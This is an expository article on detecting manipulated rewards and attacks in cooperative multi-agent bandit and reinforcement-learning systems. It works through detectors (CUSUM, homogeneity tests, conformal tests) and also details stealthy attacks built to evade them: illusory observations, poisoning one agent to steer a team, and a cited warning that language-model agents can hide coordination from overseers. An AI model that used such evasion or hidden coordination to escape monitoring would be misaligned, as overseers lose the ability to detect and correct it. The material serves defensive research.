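# Detecting manipulated rewards and attacks in communicating multi-agent learning systems

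## Learning agents, shared information and the points an attacker can reach

Multi-agent learning is the part of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn side by side and share what they find. Each agent chooses actions, receives rewards (numbers that measure how well an action turned out) and passes information to other agents. The agents may be servers deciding which product to show a shop's visitors, base stations in a radio network, robots, or language models working on a task together. Sharing makes learning faster because no agent has to try everything itself, but it also spreads mistakes. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) lists sensor faults, click fraud and fake reviews among the things that can falsify a reward. An agent that receives false rewards may then pass what it wrongly learned to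 the other agents.

### One learner and its regret

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines that look identical but have different payouts. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the standard version, in which a learner has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round, the learner picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. The learner doesn't know these distributions and sees only the rewards of the arms it picks, so it has to spend some rounds on arms that may turn out to be bad.

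Regret is the price of that ignorance: the reward lost by not having chosen the best arm from the start. If μ* is the mean reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) the mean reward of the arm the learner picks in round t, then

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

A learner that settles on the wrong arm accumulates regret in proportion to T. Good algorithms limit regret growth to log T.

The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, is one of these. For every arm the learner computes

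average reward so far + √(2 log T / n),

where n is the number of times it has picked the arm and log is the natural logarithm, and then it picks the arm with the highest sum. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose T is 10,000. An arm with 400 picks and an average of 0.79 gets a bonus of 0.21 and a score of 1.00. An arm with 50 picks and an average of 0.52 gets a bonus of 0.61 and a score of 1.13, so the learner picks it next, poor average and all.

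With probability at least 1 − 2/T², every arm's true mean stays within its bonus of the observed average in every round. When this holds, the best arm's score is never below its true mean, and a worse arm's score is never above its own true mean plus twice its bonus. The learner can therefore pick a worse arm only while twice that arm's bonus is at least as large as the gap between the two means, and each pick shrinks the bonus. For a gap of 0.3 and 10,000 rounds, the learner picks the worse arm at most about 820 times and has a regret of at most about 250, compared with 3,000 for a learner that always picks the worse arm.

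The rule uses two numbers per arm, a count and an average. An attacker who can shift the average can shift the choice.

### Ten agents, two arms and an attacker

In this example, ten agents choose between the same two arms. Arm A has a mean reward of 0.8 and arm B a mean of 0.5. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The noise parameter σ, which limits how widely rewards scatter around their mean, is 0.5, the largest value any distribution between 0 and 1 needs. The average of n rewards has a typical error of at most σ/√n, so after 100 picks of an arm, the typical error is at most 0.05. Some versions of UCB for communicating agents, such as the one in *One More Step Towards Reality* (2021), multiply the bonus by σ, so noisier rewards lead to longer exploration.

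Without an attacker, the ten agents gain a good deal from cooperating. If they share everything instantly, they act as one learner that makes ten choices a round, which is the limiting case in *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making* (2022). *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states that total regret for M agents grows as K log T with cooperation and as MK log T without it. With the team's numbers, the bound above allows about 8,200 choices of B if the agents learn separately and about 1,000 if they pool everything.

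Suppose an attacker wants all ten agents to choose B. Each agent that does so loses 0.3 per round on average, so the team loses 3 if all ten do. In the model of Zuo and colleagues, the attacker sees every agent's true reward, selects some of the agents, and replaces their rewards before they arrive, without the agents knowing. The attack cost is the total size of the changes. An attack succeeds when the agents choose the target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds and the attack cost per round also shrinks towards zero. Robustness theorems usually assume an upper limit on the attack cost, called the corruption budget.

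Suppose each reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure. To lower arm A's apparent mean from 0.8 to below 0.5 for every agent, the attacker has to turn more than three in eight of A's successes into failures. That is a lot of tampering per pick, but agents soon pick an arm that looks bad only rarely, which limits the total number of changes.

### Private observations and a common reward

In most teamwork, the world changes in response to what the agents do and no agent sees all of it, but bandits leave out both of these features. The usual model that includes them is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it with a set of agents, a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. The current state and the joint action, meaning the actions of all the agents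 together, determine the next state according to fixed probabilities. Each agent then receives its own observation, with probabilities that depend on the joint action and the new state, and the team receives one reward, R(s, a), for taking joint action a in state s. An agent's policy is a rule that chooses its next action from its own history of actions and observations.

In Dec-Tiger, a classic test problem of this kind, a tiger is behind either the left or the right door. Each agent can open a door or listen, which gives a noisy hint of where the tiger is. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left ten times in a row has good reason to open the right door. A teammate with different observations cannot tell whether the agent is acting on reliable evidence or on hints that an attacker supplied.

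The common reward makes diagnosis even harder. When one agent acts badly, every agent's reward drops by the same amount, so the drop doesn't show which agent caused it. There is also usually no known best policy to compare an agent's behaviour with, because the worst-case effort of finding one grows roughly as a double exponential.

### What agents send one another

Amato notes that if communication were instant, free and noiseless, agents should share their observations at every step, which would turn the team problem into one with a central controller. That much traffic is rarely practical, so methods differ in what agents send, when, and to whom. In Variance Based Control, for instance, an agent asks for information only when its two best actions look almost equally good, and teammates reply only if their message would change the comparison.

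The main forms of sharing look like this for agent 4 of the ten, after 1,000 rounds:

| What agents share | What agent 4 sends | What a teammate can check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | Arm A, reward 1, this round | Average, spread and timing of the rewards |
| Per-agent totals | A: 700 picks, sum 560; B: 300 picks, sum 150 | The average for each arm |
| Recommendations | "Choose A" | How A performs when the teammate tries it |
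| Messages | A learned code, such as a few numbers | Whether the code fits the teammate's own observations |
| Policy updates | Changes to the parameters of a neural network | Whether other agents' changes look similar |
| Text | "A has been reliable this month" | Whatever the teammate can confirm elsewhere |

The first three come from the bandit literature, and Shi defines all of them for a single model. Running totals hide individual rewards only if agents send them rarely. Shi's agents broadcast their totals at the end of every round, so a receiver can recover each reward by subtracting the previous total from the current one.

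*Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) describes how a team can learn when its agents share only recommendations. With K arms and n agents, each agent gets a permanent set of roughly K/n arms to explore and occasionally asks a random neighbour which arm it currently thinks is best. The agent whose set contains the best arm eventually identifies and recommends it, and the recommendation spreads from neighbour to neighbour. With 100 arms and ten agents, each agent explores about ten arms plus a few recommended ones. This greatly reduces exploration, but a recommendation comes without the evidence behind it, and an agent can test it only by spending rounds on the arm.

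Network layout also affects how quickly information spreads. Under the protocol in *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making*, messages between agents are delayed by one round for each link between them, so a warning about an attack would travel no faster than the false rewards did.

In federated learning, participants share policy updates by training on their own data and sending only the resulting changes to a common model. Text is the least structured form of shared information. Systems built from language models often communicate in free-form prose, whereas older systems used fixed message formats. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents can hide coordination in such exchanges so well that an overseer who reads everything may see nothing wrong.

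### Where an attacker can act

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes attacks on a single learner by whether they target the state of the world, the learner's observation of it, its action or its reward. The paper also shows that designing the best stealthy attack is an ordinary decision problem. An attacker can solve it by standard planning or learning, so a defender should expect competent opponents.

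Where an attacker tampers with rewards affects whether comparing the agents' records can reveal it. An attacker at the source, say at the counter that registers purchases of product A, changes what every agent receives from arm A, so all ten records are wrong but agree with one another. An attacker who can alter only agent 4's copy leaves nine unaltered records to compare it with.

Attacks on actions are less obvious. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker may replace an agent's action after the agent has chosen it, and may replace the reward before the agent receives it. Suppose agent 4 chooses A and the attacker secretly substitutes B. Agent 4 records the genuine rewards from B as rewards for A, so A's average falls towards 0.5 even though the attacker has not changed any rewards. In this example, swapping actions can lower A's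 average only to B's level, so agent 4 becomes indifferent between them and the attacker has to keep swapping. Changing the rewards too would push A below B. The 2023 paper also finds limits to attacks that change only actions or only rewards, and proposes a mixed attack that overcomes them.

Cooperation also lets an attacker alter a message between agents or take over an agent outright. An attacker who alters messages must decide which message is worth altering, and *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for making this choice arbitrarily. In the worst case, an agent that has been taken over is Byzantine, a term borrowed from distributed computing. A Byzantine agent may deviate from the protocol in any way, including by telling one teammate that A is best and another that B is.

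Unlike a Byzantine agent, an agent with poisoned rewards follows the protocol and honestly reports false data. Vial and colleagues distinguish the two cases, as do Zuo and colleagues. The team should cut off a Byzantine agent, but repair the reward channel of an honest victim. Other agents sometimes cannot tell which is which. If agent 7 only ever sees agent 4's report that A averages 0.4, it cannot tell whether agent 4 is lying or was itself given false rewards.

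Attacks also differ in when they occur. An attack during training changes what the agents learn, and the damage can persist after the attacker has gone. An attack after training leaves the policies unchanged and works through false observations, false messages or altered actions, so the agents behave properly again once the interference stops. The division is clearest in centralised training for decentralised execution, which Amato calls the most common arrangement. In it, the agents may use all available information while they learn and act on their own observations afterwards. Bandit agents have no separate training phase because they learn in every round, so an attacker can poison their learning at any time.

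### What a detector has to deliver

A detector turns the agents' records into a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. An alarm on normal data is a false alarm, and an attack that raises no alarm is a miss. Lowering the threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms. Collecting more data before deciding reduces both errors, but it lengthens the delay, which is the time from the start of the attack to the alarm. If all ten agents have moved to arm B, the team loses 600 units of reward during a delay of 200 rounds.

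Attribution means identifying the agent or channel that the attacker manipulated. Two agents that disagree about arm A know that something is wrong, but they need a third record or a reward they can trust to determine which of them is right. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list attribution among the field's open problems.

Many experiments summarize a detector's performance in one number, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of attacks that raise an alarm against the share of normal cases that do, as the alarm threshold changes. For example, a detector might give two attacked agents suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal agents scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.7 catches one of the two attacks with no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.35 catches both but raises a false alarm for one of the three normal agents. The AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A quicker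 way to calculate it is to count the pairs of one attacked and one normal agent in which the attacked agent scores higher, which here is five of the six. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

A detector with a high AUC can still be impractical, because AUC doesn't measure detection delay or reflect how rare attacks are. For example, a threshold might catch 95% of attacks and raise a false alarm in 1% of normal checks. If one check in a thousand falls on an attack, 100,000 checks would produce 95 true alarms and 999 false ones.

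The attacker adjusts to whatever test is in place. *Finding the Weakest Link* gives such an attacker two goals, to affect the system and to escape notice. An attack is stealthy only relative to a particular test or observer. Statistics determines how small and slow an attack must be to pass for chance.

Robustness is a separate aim from detection, because a robust method limits the harm without having to find out who caused it. Suppose nine agents each report an average of 0.8 for arm A and the tenth reports 0.1. The mean of the ten reports falls to 0.73, while the median stays at 0.8. Shi's theorems give a robustness guarantee. They bound the team's regret by a term for ordinary chance plus a term that grows with the corruption budget, whichever rewards the attacker altered. Robustness is often the better choice when false accusations do serious harm. However, the attacker stays in the system,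 and a guarantee that depends on a corruption budget stops holding, without any warning, once the attacker exceeds that budget.

Sharing information affects both aims, and it can help the attacker or the defenders. Zuo and colleagues prove that tampering with one agent can steer a whole team, in a model that sets no limit on the size of a single change. Vial and colleagues report an earlier proof that one malicious agent can wipe out the entire gain from cooperating if the others never block anyone. But sharing also allows agent 4's record of arm A to be compared with nine others, a check that an agent learning alone doesn't have. The open question is whether sharing helps the attacker more, by putting more victims within reach, or the defenders, by giving them more evidence.

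## When one learner can tell that its rewards have been altered

Without teammates, agent 4 has only its own record of rewards from each arm. Its ability to detect an attack from that record depends mainly on what it knew about the arm before the attack began. It can detect a serious attack on arm A within a few dozen pulls if it knows A's normal rewards, but it may never do so if it has never seen A's unaltered rewards.

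### How evidence accumulates

Suppose agent 4 knows that each pull of arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. At some unknown time, an attacker starts changing half of the 1s to 0s, which lowers the probability of a 1 to 0.4. After each pull, the agent must decide whether all its rewards so far came from the normal distribution or whether those since some earlier pull came from the attacked one.

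The best guide is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a reward is under attack than normally. A failure has probability 0.6 under attack and 0.2 normally, so it is three times as likely under attack. A success is half as likely. Taking logarithms turns the product of these ratios into a sum, in which each failure adds ln 3, or 1.10, and each success subtracts ln 2, or 0.69. On normal data the sum drifts downwards, because successes are common. Under attack it drifts upwards, by an average per pull of

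0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 0.69 ≈ 0.38.

This upward drift is the information rate, the average evidence per step that separates attacked data from normal data. In general it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is the sum over all possible rewards r of

p_attack(r) · ln[p_attack(r) / p_normal(r)].

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

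The agent doesn't know when the attack began, so it resets the sum to zero whenever it falls below zero. Otherwise a long period of unaltered rewards would make the sum very negative, and the evidence from an attack would first have to bring it back up to zero. The agent raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold. This procedure is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum.

The threshold determines how often chance alone sets off the alarm. A sequence of rewards that is 10,000 times as likely under attack as normally can't be common in normal data. Its probability there, counting from any given pull, is at most 1 in 10,000. A threshold of ln 10,000, or 9.2, therefore keeps false alarms at least 10,000 pulls apart on average. Under attack the sum climbs by 0.38 per pull and reaches 9.2 after about 24 pulls. This gives the general rule:

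expected delay ≈ ln(1 / false-alarm rate) / information rate.

When the permitted false alarms are rare enough, no detection rule can have a worst-case expected delay substantially below this ratio, and CUSUM attains that limit. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) starts from this classical lower limit.

Because the delay grows only logarithmically as false alarms are made rarer, going from one false alarm in 10,000 pulls to one in a million adds only 12 pulls of delay. The information rate affects the delay far more. An attacker who lowers A's mean from 0.8 to 0.78 produces a rate of about 0.0012 and can expect to go unnoticed for about 7,500 pulls, but A stays well ahead of B. Lowering A's mean to B's mean of 0.5 raises the rate to about 0.22, and the agent then raises an alarm after roughly 41 pulls.

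Those are pulls of A, not rounds. A successful attack makes the agent pull A less and less often, so the agent collects evidence about A more slowly and the attack takes more rounds to detect.

### How much damage a stealthy attack can do

Russo and Proutiere use the information rate to define stealth. In their model the attacker replaces the victim's actions, as in the action attacks on agent 4 described earlier. The victim sees how the world changes but not which action really took effect. It also calculates its own reward from the state it sees and the action it intended, so the reward offers no extra clue. The evidence lies in what happens next. If P(s,a) is the normal distribution of the next state after action a in state s, and P^φ(s,a) is the distribution under attack φ, then the information rate is

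I = average of KL(P^φ(s,a), P(s,a)),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the average runs over the states and actions that occur during the attack. An attack is ε-stealthy if I is at most ε. The definition extends to rewards that vary at random, by counting the reward among the things the victim observes.

Under the delay rule, a victim that tolerates one false alarm in 10,000 steps will take at least about 920 steps, on average, to detect an attack with ε = 0.01.

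Earlier work usually limited the size of each change instead, hoping that small changes would go unnoticed. Russo and Proutiere object that such a limit guarantees nothing, because it ignores both the victim's detection method and the way the system behaves. In the bandit example, changing a reward of 1 from arm A to 0 is the largest change possible, but it doesn't stand out because A often pays 0. Changing the same reward to 0.98 is a tiny change, but a single such reward reveals the attack because the arm pays only 0 or 1.

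An attacker who accepts the definition tries to do as much damage as possible while keeping I below ε. This optimisation problem is hard to solve exactly, partly because the attack affects which states the victim visits. Russo and Proutiere replace I with a slightly larger quantity that is easier to handle, which turns the problem into a linear program, a standard type that computers solve efficiently. In its best solutions, the attacker chooses the substituted action at random. This helps because a mixture of outcomes overlaps more with normal behaviour than one fixed substitution does.

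A defender can also compute the least detectable attack that causes a given loss. Comparing the results for several policies shows which policy would make it hardest for an attacker to cause that loss undetected.

Russo and Proutiere tested the trade-off on a simulated warehouse that orders stock under uncertain demand, using three attacks set to cause a similar loss. The first limited the size of each change, the second made fixed substitutions with a penalty for detectability, and the third was the optimal random attack with ε = 0.21. Detecting the random attack took about three times as long as detecting the size-limited one. The fixed substitutions gave the attacker little control, since their information rate was either about 0.56 or zero, depending on the penalty. In a second simulation, of a linear system with random noise, both damage and information rate rose as the attacker put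 more weight on damage.

The CUSUM detector in these tests was given the exact distribution of the attacked data. A real victim would have to guess that distribution or estimate it as data arrives, and would probably take longer to detect the attack.

### Checking an arm against its own past

An agent that starts from scratch doesn't know A's normal distribution, so it can't calculate a likelihood ratio, but it can check whether A's rewards look the same throughout. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) takes this idea from a 1982 method for checking rainfall records and uses it to build a detector called a test of homogeneity. The test assumes only that an honest arm's distribution never changes and that the learner knows the noise parameter σ.

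The test runs alongside the learning algorithm:

1. After each pull, the learner updates the average of all the rewards it has received from that arm.
2. It draws an interval around the average, with radius β(n) after n pulls of the arm.
3. It keeps only the range that this interval shares with all the arm's earlier intervals.
4. If no shared range is left, it raises an alarm.

The radius is

β(n) = √[(2σ²/n) · log(π²Nn² / (3δ))],

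where N is the number of arms and δ is the highest false-alarm probability the learner will accept. With two arms, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm for n = 1 is log(131.6), or 4.88, and the radius is √(0.5 × 4.88), or about 1.56. It shrinks to 0.69 after ten pulls, 0.27 after a hundred and 0.10 after a thousand.

The false-alarm bound follows from the choice of radius. For an honest arm, the probability that the average of n rewards misses the true mean by β(n) or more is at most 6δ/(π²Nn²). Summing over every possible n gives δ/N, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, and summing over the N arms gives δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its arm's true mean at all times. Each arm's intervals then all contain the same number, so they must overlap. The 5% therefore limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however long it lasts, rather than at each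 check. The n² inside the logarithm widens the intervals to allow for checking after every pull.

Suppose arm A's first 400 rewards are unaltered and average exactly 0.8. The latest interval runs from 0.655 to 0.945. An attacker then changes every reward from A to 0. The average falls slowly because it still includes the 400 unaltered rewards, and the test raises an alarm only after 200 zeros in a row. A CUSUM detector with the normal mean of 0.8 built in could raise an alarm after six zeros, with a false alarm about once in 20,000 pulls. The difference shows how much faster detection can be when the distribution of unaltered rewards is known in advance.

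Even so, the slow alarm comes before A's average falls to B's 0.5. After 200 zeros, A's average is still 0.533, and the attacker would need 240 to bring it down to 0.5. An attacker who turns only half of A's successes into failures would need 1,200 pulls, and the alarm comes after about 610. By the same arithmetic, once A has been pulled about 300 times with unaltered rewards, no attacker can push its average below 0.5 without setting off an alarm.

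Wang and colleagues argue that this is why their test catches most earlier attacks on bandits. Those attacks lower the rewards of every arm except the target by as much as needed to keep those arms looking worse. The resulting sequence of rewards no longer looks like repeated draws from a single distribution, and the intervals move apart.

### Why the first reward matters

The strongest guarantee in Wang and colleagues depends on a single random draw, the first reward r₁ from the first arm the learner pulls. Let μ_K be the true mean of the target arm, the one the attacker wants to promote. Suppose r₁ exceeds μ_K by more than β(1), the learner uses UCB, and the test detects no attack. Then, with high probability, the number of times the learner pulls the target arm is at most the largest of three quantities: one proportional to the attack cost, one that grows only with log T, and a constant.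 To succeed, an attack must make the learner pull the target arm in nearly all T rounds, at a cost per round that becomes negligible as T grows, so it fails under these conditions.

The interval from the arm's first pull extends down to r₁ − β(1), and all later intervals must overlap with it. Because the later intervals shrink towards the arm's average, that average can't settle below r₁ − β(1). If r₁ − β(1) is above the target's mean, the arm will keep looking better than the target.

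If r₁ exceeds μ_K by less than β(1), the floor lies below the target's mean and the attacker has room to work. Wang and colleagues give an attack for this case:

- It leaves the first reward alone.
- When the learner first tries each of the other non-target arms, the attack lowers the reward far enough to make the arm look bad, and then subtracts the same amount from every later reward of that arm. A constant shift doesn't change how the averages move relative to one another, so the intervals overlap as they would on an honest arm.
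- It holds the average of the first arm at r₁ − β(1) − β(n), the lowest value that still lets the new interval reach the floor.

With probability close to a level the attacker chooses, UCB then pulls the target in all but about log T rounds, and the total change the attacker makes to the rewards also grows only with log T. The paper calls an attack stealthy if the test detects it with probability at most δ, which is also the limit on the probability of a false alarm.

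Luck matters because the attacker starts without a good idea of B's rewards. An attacker who could estimate them well could also lower the first reward, and that would lower the floor.

For the two arms in the running example, the guarantee never applies. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and B's mean is 0.5, so the first reward can exceed that mean by at most 0.5, far less than the radius of 1.56. The attack can also be simpler than the published one. If an attacker who is present from the first pull turns each of A's successes into a failure with probability one half, agent 4 receives independent rewards with a mean of 0.4. An honest arm with a mean of 0.4 would produce the same kind of record, so the homogeneity test raises an alarm with probability at most 5%, and no other test on the same record could tell the attacked arm from the honest one. Longer observation only makes the agent more certain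 that A's mean reward is 0.4.

The guarantee is more useful when the arms' true means differ widely relative to the noise in their rewards. That was the case in the paper's simulations, where the noise was 0.1 and the true means came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With ten arms, the radius after one pull is 0.36, which is smaller than the difference in true means between many pairs of arms.

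Wang and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds with ten arms and 20,000 with thirty, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The test detected an influential attack from 2018 with high probability, almost regardless of the number of arms and rounds. The alarm came before UCB had pulled the target arm very often. The stealthy attack ran to the end without an alarm. The experiments support the theory, but they include only one older attack, use simulated rewards, and stop counting target pulls at the alarm. Wang and colleagues don't address what a learner should do after an alarm.

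Whether an attack can go unnoticed also depends on the learning algorithm. Similar guarantees hold for ε-greedy, which usually picks the arm with the best average and occasionally picks one at random. But Wang and colleagues construct a low-regret algorithm against which a stealthy attack almost always succeeds, whatever the first reward was. The attack exploits peculiarities in how that algorithm picks its arms. A learner that performs well on unaltered rewards may therefore still be easy to attack unnoticed.

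### Observations from a false but consistent world

The arm that appears to give a reward of 0.4 is a small example of a more general attack. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who alters what a trained agent observes but keeps the altered observations statistically close to what the agent would see without an attack. An attack is ε-illusory if it does as much damage as possible while keeping the divergence between the normal and attacked distributions of whole observation-action sequences at or below ε. This limits the evidence in a complete sequence, whereas Russo and Proutiere limit the evidence per step. If the divergence is zero and the attack still changes something, it is a perfect illusory attack, and no statistical test on the agent's observations and actions can detect it better than guessing.

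A one-step example from the paper shows how this is possible. The world starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state, picks one of two actions and receives a reward that depends on the state and the action. Without an attack, its average reward is 1.

An attacker who always reports the wrong state brings the average down to 0. But the victim sees state 1 in two thirds of its episodes instead of one third. The information rate is 0.23 per episode, so the victim can raise an alarm after about 40 episodes with a false alarm rate of one in 10,000.

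The perfect illusory attacker always lies when the true state is 1 and lies half the time when it is 2. The true state is 2 in two thirds of episodes, so the victim sees state 1 in one third of them, exactly as often as it would without an attack. The victim's average reward drops to 1/6, and that 1/6 is all the attacker gives up to go completely unnoticed.

In tasks that unfold over time, each observation must also follow plausibly from the one before. Franzmeyer and colleagues invent a false starting position, often by exploiting a symmetry of the task, and then calculate each later observation from the real laws of motion and the victim's own actions. The victim sees an imaginary system that responds correctly to its actions, while the real system behaves differently. They also train ε-illusory attacks by reinforcement learning, with a penalty that rises whenever the divergence exceeds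 ε.

The experimenters tested the attacks on four standard simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The victim had a learned anomaly detector that fed a CUSUM rule, tuned to a false-alarm rate of 3%. This detector caught two earlier kinds of attack almost every time but caught the ε-illusory attacks only rarely. Without a detector, the earlier attacks did more damage than the illusory ones. But when the experimenters counted the damage as zero in every episode that raised an alarm, the earlier attacks did almost no damage and the illusory attacks did more.

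Detection was still needed when the victim was trained to withstand attacks, because the training helped less against larger changes. When the attacker could make only small changes, randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the observations, improved the victim's results by 61% on average. With changes up to four times as large, the improvement fell to 15%.

In a small study, ten people watched a video of each of two tasks running normally, then judged whether further clips, some of them recorded under attack, showed the same system. They usually recognised the earlier attacks as suspicious, but they were about as likely to accept a clip of an illusory attack as a clip of the undisturbed system, with no statistically significant difference. The study shows that a false world with believable physics can fool a casual observer. With ten participants, short clips and no training, it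 doesn't show that people can't learn to spot such attacks.

The results depend on the assumptions that the attacker knows how the system's state changes and that the victim has no separate reward signal that could contradict its observations. Both assumptions favour the attacker. Franzmeyer and colleagues call for better detectors, policies that use them, and protection outside the software by securing the sensors and the connections that carry their readings. Of these measures, only securing the sensors and connections can work against a perfect illusion, because a better statistical test would have nothing to detect.

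### Two results on poisoned datasets

Two results on poisoned training data seem to contradict each other. A 2025 paper offers a proof that effective poisoning is always detectable, and a 2026 paper presents attacks that get past the leading defences. In both papers, the victim learns from a fixed dataset instead of choosing its own actions, but their assumptions help to explain when a learner can detect altered rewards from its own record alone.

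*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof for classification, in which a model assigns each input one of a fixed number of labels. The attacker changes some training examples, for instance by adding a small coloured square to pictures of military jets and labelling them "airliner". A model trained on these pictures may later label any military jet with such a square as an airliner.

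The Conformal Separability Test compares a suspect dataset with one that the defender knows to be clean. For a given input, the defender measures how well each possible label fits each dataset by calculating a p-value, which is roughly the share of examples in the dataset that look at least as odd as the input would with that label. Labels whose p-value exceeds a threshold count as plausible for that dataset. If no label is plausible for both datasets, the defender flags the input.

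Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the input is a jet with a coloured square. The clean data might give "military jet" a p-value of 0.70 and "airliner" one of 0.02, while the suspect data give 0.01 and 0.90. Only "military jet" is above the threshold on the clean data and only "airliner" is above it on the suspect data, so the defender raises an alarm. If both datasets were unaltered and independent, and the order of their examples carried no information, the probability of such a clash would be at most 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%.

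By the theorem, an effective attack must produce such a clash. This follows largely from the definition of "effective", which requires the attacker's label to be implausible under the clean data and the only plausible label under the poisoned data. The two sets of plausible labels therefore can't overlap. The theorem covers attackers with unlimited computing power, but it doesn't cover attacks that do harm without meeting this definition.

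The measured error rates are low. With 1% of the training data poisoned and a threshold of 0.05, the test missed 1.4% of the poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the clean ones on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On a set of traffic-sign images, it missed 1.7% and wrongly flagged no clean ones. Against Witches' Brew, a subtler attack that leaves the targeted picture untouched, it missed 9% and wrongly flagged 3%.

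*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict a number, such as a house price or an interest rate. The attacker adds data points that make the model's predictions worse in general while trying to avoid detection. A setting called α balances these aims, from pure damage at 1 towards pure stealth as it approaches 0. The measure of detectability uses two lines, one typical error above the honest regression line and one below it. Points near either line are the hardest to detect. They are far enough from the honest line to shift it but close enough to pass for ordinary scatter.

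Many defences look for outliers. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model to the points with the smallest errors and discards the rest. If the poisoned points are numerous and sit within the normal scatter, the fitted line moves towards them, and TRIM discards honest points because they now have the larger errors. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points once they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given their number. In tests on four real datasets, most defences left the model worse off than no defence at all when the attack was weighted almost entirely towards stealth.

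Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that uses the model's uncertainty. Poisoned points that don't fit the pattern of the clean data increase the uncertainty of the model's predictions, which widens the range of accepted values. BayesClean rejects points outside that range, so it doesn't have to assume in advance how many points are poisoned. It did better than most other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data were poisoned, including against stealthy attacks, and about as well as them when less was poisoned.

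The two papers differ on several points at once:

| | Conformal Separability Test | Stealthy regression attacks |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | One of a fixed set of labels | A number |
| What the attacker does | Changes existing examples | Adds new points |
| When the attack succeeds | An input confidently gets the attacker's label | Predictions become less accurate overall |
| What the defender has | A dataset known to be clean | In most defences, only the suspect data |

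The regression results don't refute the theorem, because the theorem covers neither attacks that add examples nor models that predict numbers. The clean dataset is probably the most important difference between the theorem's setting and the regression tests. One of the defences in those tests, DUTI, did have a small set of trusted examples, and it performed well on three of the four datasets.

Poisoned rewards resemble the regression case more closely, because a reward is a number and the attacker wants to shift an average. A bandit learner has the advantage that its data arrive in order, so if an attack starts late, it can compare the later rewards with the unaltered early ones. If the attack began with the first pull, the learner needs a reference from outside its own record, such as a teammate's rewards from the same arm or a verified reward, which reaches the learner through a channel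 the attacker cannot alter.

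## How one agent's poisoned rewards mislead the others

Cooperative bandit algorithms usually merge all agents' rewards from an arm into one average, because a larger sample gives a better estimate. An attacker who can alter one agent's rewards can therefore shift the average that every agent uses. A teammate's rewards can expose the attack only if the agents keep their reward records separate.

### Steering a team through one agent

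Zuo and colleagues work out this attack for CO-UCB, a cooperative version of UCB. Every agent immediately sends each reward to all the others. An arm's score in round t is its pooled average reward plus a bonus of √(α log t / 2n), where n is the number of times the team has pulled the arm and α sets how much the agents explore. All agents have the same data, so they choose the same arm.

The attacker picks one agent, say agent 4, and a target arm. Rewards from the target arm pass through unaltered. Whenever agent 4 pulls some other arm k, the attacker lowers its reward until the pooled averages satisfy

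average(k) ≤ average(target) − 2β(n_target) − Δ₀.

The attacker chooses the safety margin Δ₀. With K arms, β(n) = √[log(π²Kn²/(3δ)) / (2n)] bounds the chance error in an average of n rewards, and δ is the probability that this bound fails. The target's average can later fall by at most 2β, so the target stays ahead of arm k by at least Δ₀.

From then on, the agents pull arm k only when its bonus is larger than Δ₀. Solving √(α log t / 2n) > Δ₀ for n shows that they stop after about α log T / (2Δ₀²) pulls. On each of those pulls, the attacker must change the reward by roughly the true difference between the two arms plus Δ₀, with some allowance for chance. Adding up these changes over the K − 1 arms gives a total attack cost of order K log T.

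For arms A and B, with α = 4, Δ₀ = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, the formula limits A to about 2,300 pulls and the attack cost to about 1,520. Ten agents make a million choices over those rounds, nearly all of them B. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula because n counts the whole team's pulls. A larger team reaches the limit in fewer rounds but doesn't raise it. Because the agents choose simultaneously, they can overshoot the limit by up to one pull each, which matters only in very large teams.

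The result depends heavily on the attacker being able to make a single change of any size. Suppose all ten agents pull B once and then A once, and the rewards average 0.5 for B and 0.8 for A. After ten pulls β is 0.66, so the condition requires A's average to be about −0.93. The nine unaltered rewards from A add up to 7.2, so agent 4's reward would have to be about −16.5.

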